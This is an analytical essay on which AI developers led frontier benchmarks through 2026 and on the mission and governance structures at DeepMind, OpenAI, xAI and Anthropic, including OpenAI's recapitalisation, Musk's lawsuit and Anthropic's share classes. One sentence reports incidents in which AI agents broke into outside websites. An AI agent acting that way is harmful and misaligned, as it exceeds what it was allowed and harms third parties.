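The table below combines those results with Index scores from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores for the top three developers date from November, and the rest from September and October.

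| Developer | Model | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 97.7% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 100% | 19.3% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50 or lower | 10.1% | – |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 or lower | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 5.8% | – |
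| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | – | – |

The top three can no longer be told apart on ARC-AGI-3 when each uses its preferred setup. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, which reverses their order. The gap between Google and the two leaders is much wider on GDPx than on the Index, and Kan and colleagues conclude that Google is still "decisively behind" in nearly all the fields they test.

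Ordinary companies lead on some kinds of work. In the October results, they had the top model on three of the Index's nine tests: Google on automating office software, Meta on reading long documents, and Moonshot AI, a private Chinese developer, on tasks in a computer terminal. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Meta's Muse Wonder (6%) and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 (5%) scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra (4.8%), though three Claude models beat them all. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) noted in October that Google led on Arena, which ranks models by the answers people prefer. It described the frontier as a race between three labs, which fits the November scores better than a race between two.

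Safety filters also lower the leaders' scores. When a request looks dangerous, Anthropic's public Fable models pass it to a weaker Claude model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the Index's tasks, mostly science questions, when Artificial Analysis tested the first Fable model. Kan and colleagues found similar effects on GDPx in biology, computer security and alignment research. They suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology because its rivals refused more questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the lead even though they accept somewhat lower scores for the sake of safety.

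Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per Index task, more than any of the other 72 models that Artificial Analysis has priced. In November, OpenAI held most of the places on the list of models that no other model beats on both score and cost, and Anthropic and Meta held the rest. This suggests that ordinary companies are not using their outside income to undercut the mission-driven labs, since they should then dominate the list. Meta competes mainly at the cheap end, where its Muse Ember matches the score of Anthropic's small Haiku model at a third of the cost.

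### How the gap changed through 2025 and 2026

In the middle of 2025 the leading developers were almost level. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single estimate of capability, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 scores 129. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147, the same as OpenAI's o3, released in April. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146. OpenAI moved ahead in August with GPT-5, at 150, and Google passed it in November with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153. These estimates have error ranges several points wide, so a one-point difference means little.

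Meta was not in that contest. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to general disappointment, and Mark Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI division. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, he invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the effort.

The Intelligence Index gives the clearest record of 2026. In January, the top three developers were within two points of each other, according to The Decoder. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google took first place in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FutureSearch puts Google's margin at four points. For the summer, the table uses two Artificial Analysis sources, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and a September ranking (2026). Artificial Analysis revised the Index several times during the year, so scores from different months cannot be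 compared directly, and the gaps between developers can be compared only roughly.

| Date in 2026 | First place | Best model from an ordinary company | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (50) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (48) | 2 points behind |
| February | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 points ahead |
| 17 July | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (57) | 3 points behind |
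| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | SpaceX's Grok 4.6 (61) | 5 points behind |
| 27 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Google's Gemini 4 Argon (50) | 8 points behind |
| 17 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) | 5 points behind |

Over the summer, other developers seemed to be starting to overtake Anthropic and OpenAI. At the start of June, only those two had a model above 50 on the Index. By mid-July six developers did, including SpaceX, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai. In August SpaceX's Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and came just behind Claude Fable 5. By 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published a revised Index, Meta ranked third among developers and SpaceX fourth. Meta had gone from an embarrassing failure to third place in about 17 months, which suggests that a rich company can recover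 quite quickly by spending heavily.

The tests probably produced some of this convergence. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same Index score on 1 September, but on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, Grok scored 67.1% and Sol 92.5%. Elon Musk had predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models", but it scored 61.4% on those puzzles, lower than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra reached 95% the same month.

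The October revision of the Index supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis replaced several tests so that 60% of the score came from questions or answers that developers could not see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model on the old version, fell from three points behind the best model overall to twelve. Harder tests spread scores out, so the wider gap doesn't prove that Moonshot trained its model to pass public tests. But it does make the close scores of July and August weak evidence that SpaceX, Meta and the Chinese developers had nearly caught up. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind.

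Google, by contrast, fell behind. Its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June but had still not appeared in September. That month, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) put Google's best model tenth on the Index. Axios reported that many of Google's senior AI researchers had left, including its chief scientist. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had predicted Gemini's demise.

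Two months later Google was third again, with a model five points from the top, and SemiAnalysis admitted its mistake. The departures evidently did not stop the recovery, but the researchers who left may have done much of the work behind Gemini 4. If so, the damage would show in later models. Google fell to seventh among developers and returned to third in less than a year. Anyone who predicts that a well-funded developer will fail because of one bad release, or win because of one good one, should expect to be wrong fairly often.

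### Private models and the discoveries of 2026

Public rankings leave out models that a developer uses but doesn't sell. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5, the more capable version of Fable 5, to the public, so outside testers could not score it. Axios reported in August that the leading labs had stronger models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Google may have such models too, since Epoch AI's database includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind. The gap between the labs' best private models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

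Research results give some idea of what the private models can do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is impractical for many optimisation problems. Later that month, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, in December with an argument found by an internal model.

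In biology, Anthropic reported in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes a researcher who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a Copenhagen team, so the discovery is weaker evidence of Anthropic's lead than the work in mathematics.

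Ordinary companies have also had successes. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AFP reported in July. Seven human contestants also had perfect scores, however, so such a score doesn't show that a model can do research as hard as proving the Unique Games Conjecture. Discoveries are an uneven measure too, because developers choose which problems to attack and how widely to publicize the results. A developer that uses its compute for advertising or robots may have an equally good model without having proved any theorems.

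One of the year's major proofs came from a startup without a leading model of its own. In November, Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Its research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system used a non-public Anthropic model.

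A small company can therefore produce frontier results without paying to train a frontier model, but only if a leading lab gives it access. Anthropic gave this startup a model that the public could not buy, and it could presumably have refused. Developers that withhold their best models from the public gain a second kind of lead, because they decide which other companies can work at the frontier. Mission-driven labs currently hold most of that power.

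### Who owns the compute

The companies with the best models do not own the largest AI data centre. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the world's largest operating AI data centre by power capacity in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents most of its compute, and pays SpaceX more than $1 billion a month for time on the Colossus clusters.

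It is odd for SpaceX to rent so much computing capacity to a company whose models beat its own. If Musk were confident that more compute would put Grok in front, he would probably keep the chips. Plausibly, SpaceX has more hardware than its researchers can use well, and the rent pays for some of it while they catch up. This suggests that skilled researchers, good data and know-how are harder to buy than chips, at least for now. SpaceX can also end the deal at short notice and use the machines itself.

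Google is the only company near the top in both computing capacity and model quality. It designs its own AI chips, has enough capacity to rent a large amount to Anthropic, and makes the third-best public model. If an ordinary company overtakes the mission-driven labs in the next year or two, it is by far most likely to be Google.

Unlike SpaceX, Chinese developers are short of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still reached third place in July, which was impressive engineering with so much less hardware, but such results are hard to repeat every few months against companies whose compute keeps growing.

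### New startups with a safety mission

The lead could also pass to a new mission-driven lab, as it did once before. People who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now ranks above OpenAI on the Index.

Its closest successor in spirit is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, so a lab can raise a lot of money on its mission and its founder's reputation. But ARC Prize's results from June to November 2026 include no model from the company. Staying out of the market has spared it the commercial pressure that Anthropic faces, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is close to the frontier or years behind.

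Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, aims to make AI easier to understand and customise. Its models are respectable for a young company but far from the lead. In November its Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, well above Grok 4.7, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, less than a third of Fable 5.2's score.

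### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, and more recent leads have been shorter. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in late 2025 before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI then replaced its own best model three times, after 56, 28 and 49 days.

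A company can keep the lead longer than any one of its models by releasing new ones. Claude held first place on the Intelligence Index in June, July, early September, late October and mid-November 2026 with four different models. Google has led the Index twice, but too briefly to count as overtaking its rivals. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took first place on release, with OpenAI regaining it in between, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never led on Epoch AI's estimates.

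The lead is narrow enough that a single decision to delay a model for safety could change which company holds it. ARC Prize dates its results for Fable 5.2 to 9 November and those for Gemini 4 Carbon to the next day. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back, its best public model on the Index would have been Opus 5.5, at 59, and Google would have led with 60 for about a week, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On these scores, either mission-driven lab alone could have delayed its newest model for three months without an ordinary company leading for long, but if both had delayed, Google would be in front.

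## What became of the mission structures at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI?

A mission-driven lab can keep its lead and still become an ordinary company by changing its legal structure or selling itself. DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI each once had some formal protection for a public purpose. DeepMind and xAI now belong to ordinary companies, and outsiders can see little of that protection left. OpenAI planned in 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan after two state attorneys general intervened.

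### DeepMind's contract with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. DeepMind was an ordinary investor-backed start-up, so no charter or charity protected its aims, and the founders tried to get that protection from Google.

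DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an unnamed person familiar with the deal whom Hodson cites in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. The source said the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created it, and kept Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Neither company named the board's members, but another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders belonged to it.

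The agreement was ambitious, since it would have taken the most valuable technology out of Google's control. But it was secret, so nobody outside the two companies could check whether Google was complying. If Google had broken it, the party entitled to sue would presumably have been DeepMind, which Google owned.

The founders had informal leverage too. Hodson found that many researchers felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, which had to worry about losing them to Facebook or Apple. But Google funded DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million.

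DeepMind's work on health care showed how quickly Google could undo a safeguard. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of independent reviewers to oversee DeepMind's use of British patients' records. The panel ended two years later, when Google moved the work into its own health division. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* describes the move and the privacy fears it caused.

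The founders also spent years asking Google for a more independent legal status, through either a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. If both accounts are right, the founders had gone from sitting on the body that would control AGI to answering to one that their owner dominated.

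In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis said they needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". He announced a Scientific Board to oversee research and a closer partnership with Google's product teams. He promised to build AI safely and responsibly but didn't mention an ethics board or any limit on what Google could do with the results.

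The 2014 agreement may still exist in some form, since a company would not settle who controls AGI in a note to staff. The merger also gave Hassabis more influence in one sense, because he now ran nearly all of Google's advanced AI research, though he did so as an executive whom Google could replace.

### OpenAI begins as a charity

Google's ownership of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded it in 2015 largely to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. They made it a Delaware nonprofit whose beneficiaries were all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, so a public official would have a say in any later attempt to turn OpenAI into something other than a charity.

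The charity soon needed more money than donors would give. Musk put in $38 million over the first years. According to OpenAI, the founders were negotiating over a different structure by 2017. They created the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, raising its total investment to more than $13 billion by 2024. Investors bought a share of the profits but got no seats on the nonprofit's board, so a handful of directors with no duty to investors controlled a company that depended on investors' money.

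### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned in protest. The four gave the public and staff almost no details.

Microsoft offered to hire both men, and by 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter. Many employees also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

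There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, though people often remember it that way. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. The new board had reasons to welcome that finding, but the directors who dismissed Altman had not pointed to a dangerous model either.

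The crisis is better evidence of the limits of a board's legal power. Directors who had published their reasons and found a successor in advance might have held out longer, but their staff could still have left for a rich employer ready to hire them.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 made their money conditional on a restructuring. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. The original plan would have removed the nonprofit from any oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

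Former employees and other charities petitioned Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block it. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new company. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman conceded raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company".

OpenAI restructured because it needed money, but that need also weakened its bargaining position with the states. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring, so years of fighting two states in court would have put that money at risk. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms. She announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum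 with the company at the same time.

The recapitalisation left the OpenAI Foundation with 26% of the new PBC, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

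The OpenAI Foundation's special shares let it choose every director, whatever the size of its stake. Ebrahim therefore confuses ownership with control when he argues, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The nonprofit did give up a large financial claim, because under the old structure it would have received everything above the caps on investors' returns. That claim would have been worth most if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders hoped for.

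Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, compares the deal with the Californian health insurer Health Net's conversion from a nonprofit in 1992. Regulators required Health Net to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation. OpenAI's foundation got about a third of that percentage.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The table combines the main terms from the California Attorney General's memorandum and Delaware's list of conditions. It omits the rule that, on safety questions, directors may consider only the mission.

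| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the company | The Foundation must approve a new mission, a sale of the business and most new shares that could vote on directors | Its own directors can give up the special shares that carry this right |
| Dangerous models | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or halt a release | Nothing requires the committee to disclose whether it has done so |
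| Separate directors | The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director stay off the company's board | All the other directors may sit on both boards |
| State supervision | California gets advance notice of major changes and quarterly meetings with senior managers | Notice is not a veto |
| Public reporting | The company reports on progress toward its mission at least once a year | The company writes the report |

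The committee is the most important safeguard for day-to-day safety. It can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract that in effect makes the company's safety-related actions subject to the committee's approval. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information the directors receive, plus any further information on safety.

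These are real powers, but outsiders can't tell how the committee uses them. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release. The overlap between the boards also makes independence harder. In early 2026, Ebrahim counted only one Foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board. There are now two, the number the agreement requires.

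California can do more than receive notice of a proposed change. The attorney general can hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense. He also keeps his ordinary powers over charities, so he could go to court during the notice period. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

The states have interests of their own. California's memorandum opens with several clauses on the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion in economic impact that OpenAI brings each year, and the company agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. Voters elect the attorneys general in both states, and a future attorney general might care more about keeping a large employer than about who appoints its directors.

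### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit, like other American charities, describes its mission in public annual tax filings. Its earlier filings described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 filing, submitted in late 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim concluded from the change that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

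The filing is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The newer wording comes from the charter OpenAI published in 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. A tax form also doesn't change directors' duties, and the states required the new company to follow the charter's principles, including one on long-term safety.

However, Ebrahim also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. Directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so a director who sincerely believes that getting AI to people sooner benefits humanity could approve a risky release. If the mission included the word "safely", the same director would find that decision harder to justify.

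### Musk takes OpenAI to court

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, with about $134 billion at stake (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). Brockman testified that he had agreed with the original promise to work free from the need for financial returns. He acknowledged that his stake in the for-profit business might be worth close to $30 billion.

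Musk was an awkward defender of the charity because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected many people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either.

On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jurors took about two hours and that the judge accepted their verdict the same day. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI therefore had to show that any harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 for the second.

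The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

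These dates show a risk of relying on private lawsuits to enforce a mission. By August 2021 OpenAI had a capped-profit subsidiary and a rich investor, but it had not yet released ChatGPT, reinstated Altman or proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A donor who waited to see whether the new structure would harm the mission could have lost the right to sue before the most worrying changes happened. Musk knew far more about OpenAI's early plans than most donors would, so someone else might have had longer, but it is still hard to know when to sue over a structure that changes in small steps.

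### OpenAI puts off its listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock-market listing. In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

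In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside websites, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure for moments like this one, when it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

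It is unusual for a chief executive to praise the arrangement under which he once lost his job. But the delay is only modest evidence that the structure works, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its losses were widening, Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an initial jump. OpenAI had reportedly been leaning toward 2027 since June.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to choose directors. To end it, new shareholders would have to persuade the Foundation to give up its special shares, and California would get 21 days' notice. But shareholders could push down the share price long before that, and much of the Foundation's wealth depends on it.

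### Is the Foundation's control real?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he sees no sign that it has ever made the business follow its values. The board's attempt to dismiss Altman lasted five days and may not have been about values, so it is a weak counterexample.

Defenders of the deal point to its legal guarantees. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware senator Chris Coons welcomed an agreement under which a nonprofit "remains in control" while the company has the flexibility to compete. The defenders' best precedents are two Danish companies, Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, which have competed successfully for decades under charitable control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns little more than a quarter of the drug maker's shares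 but holds about three-quarters of the votes, and the Carlsberg Foundation has similar control over the brewer.

The Danish foundations do use their power. In October 2025, a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation led the drug maker's chairman and six other directors to step down. So a charity with a minority stake can control a large company in practice. But the foundation wanted faster change to help a business that was losing ground to a competitor, whereas OpenAI's foundation may one day have to make its company earn less.

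A foundation that owns shares in a brewer can fulfil its purpose by giving the dividends to scientists. If OpenAI's foundation did only that, it could become one of the world's great charities without affecting how the company builds AI.

The defenders are right that the Foundation's legal powers are stronger than anything that binds Google or Meta, and that OpenAI can't remove them quietly. But, as Weissman says, nobody has shown the Foundation using those powers to put safety ahead of revenue. A documented case of the committee delaying a valuable model would answer him better than another clause in the agreement.

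### xAI drops its public purpose

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required the company to assess that impact every year and publish a report.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records cited by MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It didn't announce the change, and hardly anyone noticed. A year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form, and Musk's lawyer described it as a benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the records. xAI had never published an impact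 report, according to Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC investigation.

Musk has not explained the decision. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, but Anthropic, which is also a PBC, has raised far more, so the status was probably not a serious obstacle to raising money. More likely, xAI dropped it because it brought paperwork and some legal risk, and nobody with a say in the decision valued it. The duties of a benefit corporation meant little if the company could simply stop being one.

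In under three years, xAI went from a benefit corporation to a division of the rocket company SpaceX. It had already given up its benefit corporation status when SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and controls most of its votes, spent much of that period accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

### Who has to agree to the change

The need for money explains much of the timing of changes to the labs' mission structures. DeepMind sold itself to a company that could pay for its research, and OpenAI restructured when investors demanded it. But money alone doesn't explain how much of its structure each lab kept, because OpenAI needed capital at least as badly as the others and kept far more.

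The better explanation is that OpenAI needed permission from two public officials who had nothing to gain from the conversion as shareholders or employees. They could hold up a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and former employees and charities knew to petition them. Musk, by contrast, could end xAI's benefit status without asking any outsider, and DeepMind's founders could only ask Google, their owner, for independence, which it refused. Publicity also helped OpenAI's critics, since nobody can object to a change made in an unread state filing or under a secret contract.

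Guardians are in a stronger position when they can block a change than when they have to start a fight, so the failure of OpenAI's board in 2023 is only an apparent counterexample. The board had the law on its side, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman did not work for the company. But the four had to remove a popular chief executive and then keep the company running, while the attorneys general only had to withhold their approval. If the attorneys general had done so, OpenAI would have stayed as it was, and its employees would have had much less reason to leave overnight.

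The Safety and Security Committee falls between the two. It can protect the public by refusing to approve a release, which is easier than dismissing a chief executive. But a refusal would cost OpenAI revenue within weeks, and employees and investors would notice immediately. The attorneys general can help protect the committee's formal powers, but they can't give its members the courage to use them. Their intervention therefore did much more to prevent conversion than erosion.

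Other labs would find OpenAI's protection hard to copy. The attorneys general had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity and a charity still owned its assets. A new lab could begin the same way, but it would soon need to sell shares to pay for chips, and most founders now start with a company that can sell them.

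## Can Anthropic's mission structure withstand public shareholders?

Anthropic's mission structure relies on its charter, a trust agreement and several special classes of stock. No attorney general oversees it as California's oversees OpenAI's, because Anthropic was never a charity. Public investors can't vote away the structure's protections, however many shares they buy. The greater risk comes from the founders and employees, whose votes the structure depends on and whose wealth now rises and falls with the share price.

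Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because public benefit corporation status alone doesn't make directors accountable for how they treat the public interest. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Zinner writes that it gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026.

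### Five classes of stock

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", which works mostly by separating voting power from financial stake. The table draws on the prospectus and Lichtenberg's account of the share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | General vote | Claim on profits | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | 49.9% in total | Yes | The only class on sale to the public |
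| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | No | Lapses when most founders have left |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None | Yes | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes only on a few specified protections |

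The founders' Class F share is the main defence against outside investors. It lets the founders decide ordinary shareholder resolutions and elect any director the trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic can issue more stock without diluting it. The founders could give away 98% of their own stock and keep control. The company warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." that comes to a vote.

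Suppliers have even less say. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, including Amazon's 14.6% after the listing, but have no general vote. If they sold their shares to the public, the buyers would get votes, but would share the same 49.9% of the vote with everybody else.

Public shareholders could gain power if the founders quarrel seriously, perhaps over a dangerous model. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, who would then decide three board seats. Insiders would still cast some of the Class A votes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

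In the other situation, the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven left in it for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election at a time. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

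### The seventh director

The trust fully controls only three of the seven board seats, though most summaries give it four. Ortutay (2026) explains why in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

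Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

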